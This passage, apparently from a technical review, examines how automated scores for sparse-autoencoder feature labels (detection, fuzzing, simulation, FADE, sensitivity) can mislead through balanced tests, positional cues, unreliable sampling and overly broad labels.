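| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
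| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Replacing random negatives with hard ones lowers the score for every model. The labels' margin above the chance level of 0.5 shrinks by about 40% when Qwen is the explainer and about 30% when Mistral is. With Qwen explaining, labels for Gemma 2 9B's features score 0.83 on random negatives and those for GPT-2's score 0.75, but both score 0.68 on hard negatives. One possible reason is that labels for the larger model's features identify the general subject well but miss the details that separate one feature from its neighbours. The evidence is limited to one SAE per model, Wikipedia text and mid-sized explainers, and differences of a few hundredths between models could be noise.

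Neighbouring features can also have the same label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) looked at 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand. About 82% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 had the label "plural nouns". Ordinary detection could give all 101 a high score, because it doesn't compare features with each other.

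Some of this overlap is harmless, because the 101 features come from two models and 18 layers, and a model may well track plural nouns in several places. But for some of these features, the researchers noted narrower conditions, such as algebra or scientific text, that the shared label leaves out. McCann proposes a test that pairs text activating only the labeled feature with text activating only a similar one. A label that fits both equally well would score about 0.5. McCann did not run the test, which would cost roughly 32 times as much as a single detection score.

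Some methods find hard negatives with less compute. delphi has an option to search for inactive excerpts that are close in meaning to active ones. It then also shows some of them to the explainer, so that the label can exclude them. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also choose negatives by similarity, because labels tend to be too broad.

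### Why a high score can go with very low precision

Even with a fair choice of inactive excerpts, a balanced test says little about precision on ordinary text, where inactive excerpts vastly outnumber active ones. Let r be the share of active excerpts that the scorer accepts, f the share of inactive excerpts that it wrongly accepts, and p the share of all excerpts that activate the feature. Then

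precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If a scorer using a label accepts 85% of active excerpts and 15% of inactive ones, the label's detection score is 0.85, which would put it at about the top quarter of the Gemma 2 9B labels. Its precision on a balanced test is also 85%. But if the feature is active on only one excerpt in 1,000, precision falls to about 0.6%. Out of 100,000 excerpts, the scorer would accept 85 of the 100 active ones and 14,985 of the 99,900 inactive ones.

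| Inactive excerpts wrongly accepted | Precision if half of excerpts are active | Precision if 1 in 1,000 is active |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 99% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 46% |

A test with 100 inactive excerpts is too small to tell these last two rows apart. If the scorer rejects all 100, its rate of wrong acceptance could still be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would put precision below 3%. To show that precision is at least 50%, the scorer would have to reject about 3,500 random inactive excerpts without a mistake. Hard negatives expose errors with far fewer excerpts, but they can't replace random ones in this calculation because f has to be the error rate on ordinary text.

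The calculation also affects the choice between narrow and broad labels. Suppose a narrower label leads the scorer to accept 70% of active excerpts and 5% of inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy, 0.825, is lower than that of the 85/15 label, but when one excerpt in 1,000 is active, its precision is 1.4%, more than double. So the specific labels written from top excerpts, which rank slightly lower in Paulo and colleagues' tests, may be better for finding text that activates a feature.

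Switching to AUROC does not solve the problem, because a label's AUROC can stay high as its precision falls towards zero. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes that precision depends on how common the positive cases are, while summaries based on the ROC curve do not. Oikarinen and colleagues found that most measures work well on balanced data, and argue that a measure should also work for units that are rarely active.

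Paulo and Belrose (2025) encountered the problem in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M. Exactly 32 features are active on each token, or about one in 1,000. They then had Llama 3 8B predict every feature's activation from its label and the preceding text, and replaced the real activations in the model with these predictions.

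Even a predictor that correctly rejected 99% of inactive features would wrongly accept about 320 per token, ten times the number that are active. This one rejected about 80%, which implies about 6,500 false positives per token. With its predictions, Pythia performed about as badly as a model that had barely begun training. The researchers then adjusted the predictions so that each feature was active about as often as it should be. This removed many false positives but also many correct predictions, and Pythia still performed about as badly as it would with the layer's contribution deleted.

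Some of these errors probably came from Llama 3 8B, a small model that may have applied good labels badly, although Paulo and Belrose mainly blame labels that are not specific enough. Detection scores were still useful for ranking the labels, since those with higher scores led to fewer errors of both kinds. Replacing only the features with the highest detection scores did less damage than replacing randomly chosen ones.

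## Whether a score reflects the label or the way the test was built

A label's score depends on the label, but also on the formula, the choice of excerpts, the placement of any marks and the model that does the scoring. Researchers can separate these influences by changing one and holding the rest fixed. The score should fall if they introduce errors into a correct label, and drop to about chance if they replace the label with another unit's. It should stay roughly the same if they keep the label but test it on fresh excerpts.

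### Damaging a correct label

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the formulas on their own, without a language model as scorer. They took units whose correct concept they knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, and datasets that mark every input on which the concept is present. They then altered the marks in two ways:

- In the missing labels test, they deleted each mark with a probability of one half. The result resembles a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that is active on all cats.
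- In the extra labels test, they added marks to random inputs until there were twice as many. This resembles a label that is too broad, such as "animals" for a unit that is active only on dogs.

To pass, a measure's score only had to drop by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units in every version of both tests.

It is easy to work out what happens to an ideal unit that is active on one input in 1,000. The correct label scores 1 on every measure below, and the altered labels score as follows:

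| Measure | Half the marks deleted | Marks doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Intersection over union | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

(Intersection over union, or IoU, is the number of inputs that fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of the two.)

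As in the "stop" example, balanced accuracy barely changes when a label becomes too broad. If the unit is active on a share p of inputs, doubling the number of inputs the label marks lowers balanced accuracy by p / (2(1 − p)). This drop is below 0.001 when p is less than about 0.2%, and many SAE features are active less often than that. AUROC has the same weakness, since it equals balanced accuracy when the predictions are yes or no.

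Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, F1, IoU, cosine similarity (which resembles correlation but does not subtract the averages) and AUPRC, the area under a curve of precision against recall. On real units from vision and language models, doubling the marks lowered the correlation for 99.9% of units. It lowered AUROC for 59% of units and did not lower recall for any.

The choice of test inputs matters as much as the formula. When Oikarinen and colleagues computed the same correlation on 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, doubling the number of inputs marked as matching the label lowered the correlation for only 60% of units. F1 would have a similar problem on the balanced tests that many pipelines use. For a unit that is active on one in 1,000 excerpts, doubling the marks adds an average of about 0.1 false positives to a test with 100 active excerpts and 100 random inactive ones,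 so F1 would not change in nine tests out of ten. A better measure therefore helps only if the test includes enough inactive text or corrects for how rare the unit is.

The researchers also checked how consistently each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, on a scale where a perfect measure scores 1 and guessing would score close to 0. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88. F1 scored 0.81, recall 0.67, and correlation on top-and-random samples 0.66.

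Oikarinen and colleagues say that a reliable measure must pass their two tests, but that passing them isn't enough to show a measure is reliable. They ran the tests on neurons and linear probes (weighted sums of neurons trained to detect a concept), not on SAE features. The tests also used annotations from existing datasets, so they don't account for mistakes a language model makes when it applies a label.

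### Scoring without the label

In October 2026 Chen asked how well one could score on existing tests without reading the label. The main data were fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 randomly chosen features of one GPT-2 small SAE. Almost all the scorers were Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. Each feature had 20 active excerpts and five inactive ones.

Neuronpedia cuts its active excerpts to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91% of them, and the marks nearly always include it. On inactive excerpts, the software picks random positions to mark but restarts its random number generator from the same seed each time. The marks therefore land in the same places on every inactive excerpt, and almost never on the ninth token.

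Chen found that a simple rule, accepting an excerpt if its centre token has a mark, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models, which had the label, averaged 0.838.

Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks on inactive excerpts were instead in truly random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on 523 of 1,001 runs, which is no clear lead. But another rule uses only the number of marks, so it doesn't depend on their positions. Inactive excerpts have 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9, and this rule scores 0.969.

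Other pipelines have different cues:

| Test | What the rule uses | Rule without label | Scorer with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Mark on the centre token | 0.979 (0.880 with random positions) | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B (12 features) | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi fuzzing, GPT-2 small (50 features) | Mark on one fixed token | 0.978 | not run |
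| OpenAI simulation, GPT-2 XL (400 neurons) | Order of the excerpts | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The last row gives correlations and the others balanced accuracy. Detection has no marks, so it can't have these fuzzing cues.

The released files for the OpenAI neurons list each neuron's five top excerpts first, so the rule predicts 1 for every token in those five and 0 for every other token. GPT-4 did not see this order when it made its predictions in 2023, so it cannot have relied on it. The comparison shows how much of a simulation score a predictor can get by recognising the top excerpts without identifying which tokens in them are active.

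Chen makes this precise by splitting the score into two parts:

score = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between predicted and real activations after subtracting each excerpt's average, and r_b is the correlation between the averages. η measures how much of the variation in the real activations lies between excerpts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and η̂ is the same measure for the predictions. If a predictor gives every token in an excerpt the same number, η̂ is 1, the r_w term is zero, and the score can be at most η. For OpenAI's neurons, η averages 0.288. GPT-4's score of 0.160 is well below that, so the score alone is not enough to show that GPT-4 found the right tokens.

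### Whether scorers use the label

The scorers may not have used the shortcut, even though it was available. Chen looked for fuzzing excerpts on which the centre mark pointed to the wrong answer, and found 16 for each of three scorers in the 50-feature runs. Eleven were active excerpts with no mark at the centre, of which the scorers correctly accepted nine, nine and ten. The other five were inactive excerpts with a centre mark, and all three scorers correctly rejected them all. The scorers therefore followed the misleading cue in at most five of 48 judgements.

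This is a small sample, and the number of marks may still have influenced the scores. Scorers did somewhat better on features for which the number of marks revealed more about the correct answer, although those features may simply have been easier. In Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, however, randomly assigned labels had a median fuzzing score of 0.51. A scorer that relied on the marks would have done well even with the wrong label, so this result is evidence against such an influence.

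Swapping labels between features is the most direct check, because the excerpts, marks and scorer all stay the same. Chen applied it to new excerpts without the position cue. For 49 GPT-2 small features, these were 64-token stretches of web text, five active and five random, with the peak at a random position in the active ones. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The correlations were:

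| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev with the feature's own label | 0.331 |
| Jev with a shuffled label | 0.013 |
| Best fixed position, same for all features | 0.015 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the feature's own label | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a shuffled label | 0.019 |

About 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from the within-excerpt part of the formula, so Jev was mostly finding the right tokens. This is good evidence that the labels contain real information and that a scorer can use it. However, the evidence comes from a single SAE, and Jev's developer has not disclosed the model's design or training data.

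The level of a score is harder to defend. On Neuronpedia's short, centred excerpts, the same scorer averaged 0.478 for the same features, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower on the natural text. Differences in the length and mix of excerpts may explain some of that drop. The order of the features changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets, and Chen's pre-specified test did not show that the position cue reorders features. Existing scores may therefore still be useful for ranking features within one pipeline, even where their absolute values mean little.

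Training a scorer on such data is riskier because the scorer can learn to predict active tokens without using the labels. Chen trained a small network on Neuronpedia's excerpts to predict which tokens are active. When given the labels, it scored 0.526 on new features. A version trained without labels scored 0.438, or 83% as much.

Chen also tried to find the best of several labels for the same feature. When Chen split each feature's excerpts in half, the best label differed between the halves for 25% to 31% of the 49 features. Guessing would have produced a disagreement about half the time, because most of the features had two labels. About ten excerpts were too few to decide between the labels.

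### Repeating the test

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, from July 2026, measures this kind of instability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within))

The "within" variance is how much one feature's score changes when researchers repeat the test. Suppose the features' long-run scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and repeated scores for the same feature have a standard deviation of 0.2. The ICC is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2. The paper treats values under 0.5 as poor and those of at least 0.75 as good. The estimated ICC can be slightly negative when repeated scores for one feature differ as much as scores for different features.

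The researchers sampled up to about 270 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. Gemini Flash wrote and scored the labels. They then changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

- the corpus, with two collections of general web text (the Pile and C4), Wikipedia and computer code
- the random draw of excerpts, with five draws from the same corpus
- the explainer, with GPT-4o mini as the alternative
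- the wording, with three paraphrases of each label

| What changed | Simulation: Pythia | Simulation: Apertus | Detection: Pythia | Detection: Apertus | Fuzzing: Pythia | Fuzzing: Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Draw | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

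Paraphrasing a label changes its simulation or detection score little, but changing the excerpts changes it a lot. For one Pythia feature, the explainer wrote exactly the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", for three of the five draws of excerpts. The label's simulation scores for those three draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, while its detection score was 0.65 each time.

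Low agreement between corpora doesn't necessarily indicate an error, because a feature may behave differently in code and in encyclopedia articles. But this explanation is less convincing for the poor agreement between the Pile and C4.

I would expect a larger test to be more stable than these numbers suggest.

Each draw contained only ten active excerpts from the feature's 100 strongest, and detection added ten inactive ones. Pythia's detection scores averaged about 0.62, which is what a scorer would get by accepting a quarter of the active excerpts and rejecting every inactive one. For such a scorer, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 0.07. The actual standard deviation across features was 0.05 to 0.06 in each draw, so the test was too small to tell the features apart.

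The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to predict the reliability of a longer test, gives a rough estimate of the effect of adding excerpts. With ten times as many, the ICC for detection across draws would rise from 0.18 to about 0.68 for Pythia and from 0.07 to about 0.43 for Apertus, provided that the errors are independent. Paulo and colleagues' tests, with 100 active excerpts, were about that size. The high figures for wording are probably too high, because all versions of a label were tested on the same excerpts. If those excerpts happened to be favorable, every version's score rose, and the increase looked like a lasting property of the feature.

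The simulation results are also weak evidence about standard simulation. Pythia's average score over all features ranged from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another, and the five draws ranked in the same order for Apertus. Independent random variation should largely average out over so many features, so something common to all the features in a draw, perhaps the ranks of the chosen excerpts, probably shifted the scores. Under the published prompt, the model also gives one number per text, while OpenAI's method predicts one per token.

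The ICC measures whether a score repeats (reliability), not whether it reflects the label's accuracy (validity), so even a perfectly repeatable score can be wrong. For example, the overly broad label "stop" would score well every time in a detection test that uses random inactive excerpts.

The researchers also compared three types of SAE, and the type accounted for at most 15% of the variance in any score, less than the pipeline choices combined. If two papers use different excerpts and report different scores for their SAEs, the excerpts could easily be the reason.

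### Why fuzzing can agree with people and still be unstable

Fuzzing had the highest correlation with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study, at 0.69, yet *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* advises against relying on it alone. Both can be right, because the test worked much better in the first study, where the median label scored 0.76 with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. In the second, average scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance, so most of the differences between features may have been noise.

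Reliability also limits a score's correlation with any other measure, which in expectation cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. The ICC of 0.35 for fuzzing across draws on Pythia would cap the correlation with human ratings at 0.59, and Apertus's 0.16 would cap it at 0.40. A correlation of 0.69 implies a reliability of at least 0.48, though with only 81 rated labels, the true minimum could be as low as 0.3. The first test was therefore likely more reliable, but this doesn't prove it.

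Fuzzing's agreement with human ratings may also depend partly on the features themselves. If a feature is active on one obvious word, people will probably rate its label highly, and the marks will be easy for a scorer to judge. Fuzzing could then agree with human ratings across features without being very good at choosing between two labels for the same feature.

### Labels for models that have learned nothing

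Features of this easy kind are common even in untrained models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. One version was the model before training. For two others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size. They replaced the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input) in only one of these two.

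One control kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing.

In the largest model, the fuzzing AUROC was similar for the trained and random versions, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

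A random network can produce features that are easy to label because it still turns each token into a consistent pattern of activity. An SAE can pick out these patterns, and the features in the random models included ones for "trainers", "papers" and "tasks". To measure how common this was, the researchers calculated the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

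where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation, across its top examples, that falls on token i. H is zero if the feature is active on only one token, and it grows as the activation spreads over more of them. It tended to be low for the random models. In trained models it rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features. Some features of the trained 6.9B model combined high entropy with a high score, whereas in the random versions a wider spread of tokens generally went with a lower score.

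This result is more informative about features than about labels. "The word 'papers'" may be an accurate label for a feature of a random network, and in that case a high score is correct. But the score can't establish that the feature reflects anything the model learned. The control also supports the scores, since they fell to about chance when the features had no consistent connection to the text.

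Single-word features can raise an SAE's average score and hide poor labels for its more abstract features. Labels can be too broad even for simple features. One feature in a random model had "small" as the active word in all its listed top examples, but its label covered adjectives describing size in general. Fuzzing could easily miss this error, because "small" fits the label.

Heap and colleagues studied only the Pythia family, with one explainer and 100 features per SAE. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

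### What a trustworthy score must report

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a label only if it beats every label-free rule chosen in advance, on the same excerpts, and if shuffling the labels brings it down to the level of those rules or below. Readers need several other facts to judge a score:

- The measure and the unit's frequency. The measure should pass both the missing and extra labels tests, and a balanced test also needs the share of ordinary text on which the unit is active.
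- The construction of the excerpts. This includes where the researchers cut them, how they placed any marks, how they chose inactive text, and whether the explainer had already seen any of the test excerpts. In delphi's code, Chen found that 10 of each feature's 50 test excerpts had also gone to the explainer.
- The way the researchers computed the activations. When Chen recomputed GPT-2 small activations without the special token that marks the start of a text, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.08. With the token it was 0.98.
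- The corpus, the number of excerpts and the number of independent draws, with a measure of stability. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* suggests an ICC of at least 0.5, and at least twice as much overlap between the top-ranked features in different draws as chance would produce.
- The names and versions of the explainer and the scorer.
- For simulation, the part of the score that comes from differences within excerpts.
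- For claims about what a model has learned, the score for a version of the model with random weights.

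## Precision and recall measured on new text

Stored excerpts rarely reveal that a label is too broad, because few of them match the label without activating the neuron or feature. Researchers can get more text of this kind by searching a larger corpus or having a language model write it.

Searching a corpus doesn't always expose a wrong label. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears in the corpus only after "Hello", the explainer will probably leave "Hello" out of the label, and every excerpt will still fit it. A newly written sentence such as "I met Tom" would expose the error.

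### GPT-2 XL neurons in 2023

An early test of this kind, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, is now mainly of historical interest, because it covers the neurons of an old model and the labels that GPT-4 wrote for them in 2023. It is still one of the few to report precision and recall separately. The researchers drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, and built two sets of sentences for each:

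1. To test precision, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the label, and then for a sentence containing each one.
2. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for words and phrases that activate the neuron, kept the sentences around them, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each word or phrase fits the label.

Any activation above zero counted as active. When the researchers checked the sentences by hand, more than 95% were valid. Most of the mistakes involved labels about spelling, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters in a token. The researchers used a program to check those labels instead. They also removed ambiguous sentences.

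The labels had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and a mean F1 of 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so the original labels did contain information about their neurons. But the neurons were inactive on more than a third of the text that fit their labels, and half of the text that activated them didn't fit. Labels about the form of a word had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

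These rates apply to the test sentences, not to ordinary text. Each of the 20 words counts equally, however rare it is, and recall depends on how many sentences of each kind the test includes.

Some of the errors follow a pattern. GPT-4 labeled one neuron "days of the week", but the label left out the effect of the preceding word "on". The neuron was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and it tended to be inactive on days that did not.

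Another neuron was labeled as responding to small or minor changes. The researchers replaced each adjective in their test sentences with its opposite, so that "a minor turning point" became "a major turning point", and the neuron was about as active as before. It seems to respond to the size of a change, whether large or small. The researchers read 100 labels with recall errors by hand and found at least six that had missed an opposite in this way. More often, the missed text was unrelated to the label but formed a coherent group, as expected from a polysemantic neuron.

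Ambiguous wording can also make a label's precision hard to define. One label reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron is active only on periods, this label is correct when read as "periods" but too broad when read as all sentence-ending punctuation. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL contain the similarly vague phrase "related to". The researchers suggest that a formal language might work better than English, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) has since tried a structured language for labels.

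Across the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. With 300 neurons, the standard error is about 0.06, so the true correlation could well be zero. The result shows that, among labels that score above 0.8, a higher simulation score does not indicate better precision and recall. All of these neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, so the correlation is weak evidence about whether a label that scores 0.8 is better than one that scores 0.2.

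### SAE features: written and natural text

OpenAI's 2024 paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* measured precision and recall for SAE features, using the token-pattern labels mentioned earlier. To build a label, a program takes an excerpt that activates a feature of GPT-2 small and finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half of the original activation. It then replaces any token that makes no difference with a wildcard. The program builds each pattern from up to 16 random activations and tests its recall on another 16. One feature's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. Another feature's pattern did poorly on both, with a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

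In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary English labels on both natural text and text written for the purpose. They defined four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

Clarity is the one based on written text. GPT-4o mini writes texts from the label, and the researchers compare the unit's activations on these with its activations on random natural text. If A is the AUROC for telling the two groups apart by activation, then

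clarity = |2A − 1|

Suppose that random text never activates a sparse feature, and that a share s of the written texts does. A written text that activates the feature ranks above every random text, and one that doesn't ties with all of them. With ties counting half, A = s + (1 − s)/2, so clarity equals s, which is the label's precision on written text.

Responsiveness uses natural text, some that activates the unit most strongly and some that activates it less. GPT-4o mini rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the label. The researchers discard the texts rated 1 and apply the same formula to those rated 0 or 2.

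Purity uses the same ratings to measure whether the unit activates strongly only on text that fits the label. It is the unit's average precision as a detector, taken over all activation thresholds. This precision corresponds to recall as defined earlier, so low purity suggests that the label leaves something out.

Faithfulness is an intervention test. The researchers set the unit's activation to several levels and have GPT-4o mini judge how often the model's continuations express the label. If R₀ is that share with the unit at zero and R_max is the highest share at any level, then

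faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

One of their examples shows why a label needs more than one measure. A feature is active on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". Clarity is low because a model that writes about belts will mostly write about clothing, which doesn't activate the feature. Responsiveness and purity are high because they are measured on natural text, much of which the researchers select by activation, so it contains few mentions of ordinary belts. Top-and-random sampling misses the error for the same reason.

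Puri and colleagues took 1,000 random units from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, or from an SAE on that layer, for each comparison. They tested Neuronpedia's labels and labels from their own pipeline:

| Units | Source of labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Own pipeline | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | Own pipeline | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
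| SAE with 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | Own pipeline | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

If the approximation above holds, only about 29% to 57% of the texts written from an SAE feature's label activate the feature. The researchers' own labels score higher than Neuronpedia's, but the comparison favours their labels because the researchers had used FADE to improve their prompts.

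SAE features score higher than neurons on natural text and lower on written text. Puri and colleagues think this is because features are narrower, so a slightly imprecise label can miss them. That is plausible, but part of the gap may come from the measure. A neuron's activation varies continuously, so a text that comes close to the right concept can still rank above random text. An SAE feature's activation is zero if it falls just short of the threshold, so a text that comes close may rank no higher than random text.

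Labels for SAE features scored higher when a stronger model wrote them. GPT-4o's labels had a clarity of 0.61 and a purity of 0.73, compared with 0.39 and 0.35 for Llama 3.2 1B's. Giving the explainer 50 excerpts instead of 5 raised clarity only from 0.56 to 0.60.

Puri and colleagues also compared FADE with simulation scores. They used existing labels for Llama 3.1 8B's neurons, written by an explainer trained to do well on simulation. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the average neuron, and their purity was worse. Because this comparison isn't confined to high scorers, as the −0.1 correlation for GPT-2 XL was, it is stronger evidence that choosing labels by simulation score does little to improve their accuracy on other tests. The result may be specific to that explainer, though, since training on a score tends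 to make the score less informative.

### Later explainers and pattern checks

A 2026 study measured precision on written text more directly. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, had GPT-5.4 mini write texts from each label and counted how many activated the feature. They took the labels from Neuronpedia, where GPT-4o mini writes the default ones and users can request others. Each cell gives the results for two layers of the model:

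| Model studied | GPT-4o mini explains | GPT-5 explains | Claude Sonnet 4.5 explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 21%, 28% | 39%, 49% | 40%, 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34%, 28% | 54%, 47% | 56%, 50% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38%, 16% | 35%, 19% | 44%, 19% |

With the default labels, between 62% and 84% of the texts did not activate the feature. The stronger explainers did much better on two of the models but only slightly better on Gemma 2 27B. The exact percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count, so they are more useful for comparing explainers than for estimating precision.

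A label can be true of a feature's examples but far too broad. One example is the default label for a Gemma 2 9B feature, "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text written from this label, about a button in an HTML template, produced an activation of zero. An explainer trained by He and colleagues gave a label about the programming language Dart and some of its libraries. A text written from that label produced an activation of 135.5, well above the previously recorded maximum of 80.6.

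*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* reports more favourable results from an informal check. The researchers asked language models to turn the labels of some of their features into regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, and compared the matches with the activations. F1 was at least 99.5% for about half of these features. The other half had high recall but lower precision, to varying degrees.

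These features came from Gemma 2 2B SAEs, some of them adapted for recognising AI-written text, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the labels. Many of the features that matter most for recognising AI-written text are active on a single word or punctuation mark, and have labels such as "the word 'thorough'". Such labels are easy to get right and to turn into a pattern, so the result may not hold for features with more abstract meanings.

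### Is the label or the feature at fault?

When a text fits a label but the feature is inactive, the label may have left out a condition that the feature depends on. Or the label may describe the concept well, and the feature may miss some instances of it. In that case, no explainer could fix the problem by writing a better label.

One known cause of such misses is feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has a feature for mathematics and a narrower one for algebra. Training rewards the SAE for using few features at a time, so it may activate only the narrower feature on a passage about algebra. The label "mathematics" then has imperfect precision, even though it is the obvious name for the broader feature.

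Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using labels. They collected 15 short excerpts that activate a feature, gave them to GPT-4.1 mini with the active tokens marked, and asked it for similar new texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of ten new texts that activate it.

The study's main results concern an SAE with about a million features, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers sampled 10,000 features and kept the 2,061 that met two conditions. Each feature had to be active at least 15 times in two million tokens, and at least 90% of its excerpts had to still activate it after the researchers cut them to about 21 tokens. The study therefore leaves out rare features and many that depend on a longer context.

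Most of the remaining features had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so chance could account for some of the 82. A feature that is active on 80% of such texts in the long run would be active on five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time, but it is very unlikely to be active on two or fewer. Eight features had a sensitivity of zero, three of them possibly because the new texts began with the key words and so gave the feature no context.

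To check whether GPT-4.1 mini had misunderstood what the excerpts had in common, Tian and colleagues took 62 new texts that had failed to activate the feature they were written for and mixed them with 24 real activating excerpts and 16 texts written for other features. People who didn't know which was which compared each text with the feature's examples. They rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the real excerpts, and rated only one failed text as unrelated. They rated all 16 texts for other features as weakly related or unrelated.

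The failed texts look right to human raters, but the feature may not be at fault. For example, a feature might be active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If neither the writer nor the raters noticed this condition, the feature would fail on many plausible new texts, though a more careful explainer might still find the condition. The measured shortfall in sensitivity is therefore an upper limit on how much of the problem lies with the feature itself, at least for the texts tested.

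Sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew. Among Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 2B SAEs, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features are active, and it also appeared in all seven types of SAE they tested with smaller dictionaries. Puri and colleagues had also found lower scores for larger SAEs, and suggested that finer concepts are harder to put into words. That can't be the whole explanation, because Tian and colleagues' test doesn't require putting concepts into words.

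Even so, the label is probably the larger problem. In the tests by He and colleagues, results for Gemma 2 9B improved by about 20 percentage points when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o mini as the explainer. The SAEs were unchanged, so at least that much of the shortfall came from the labels. In preliminary tests, Tian and colleagues also added a machine-written label to the excerpts they gave GPT-4.1 mini. The new texts then activated the feature less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

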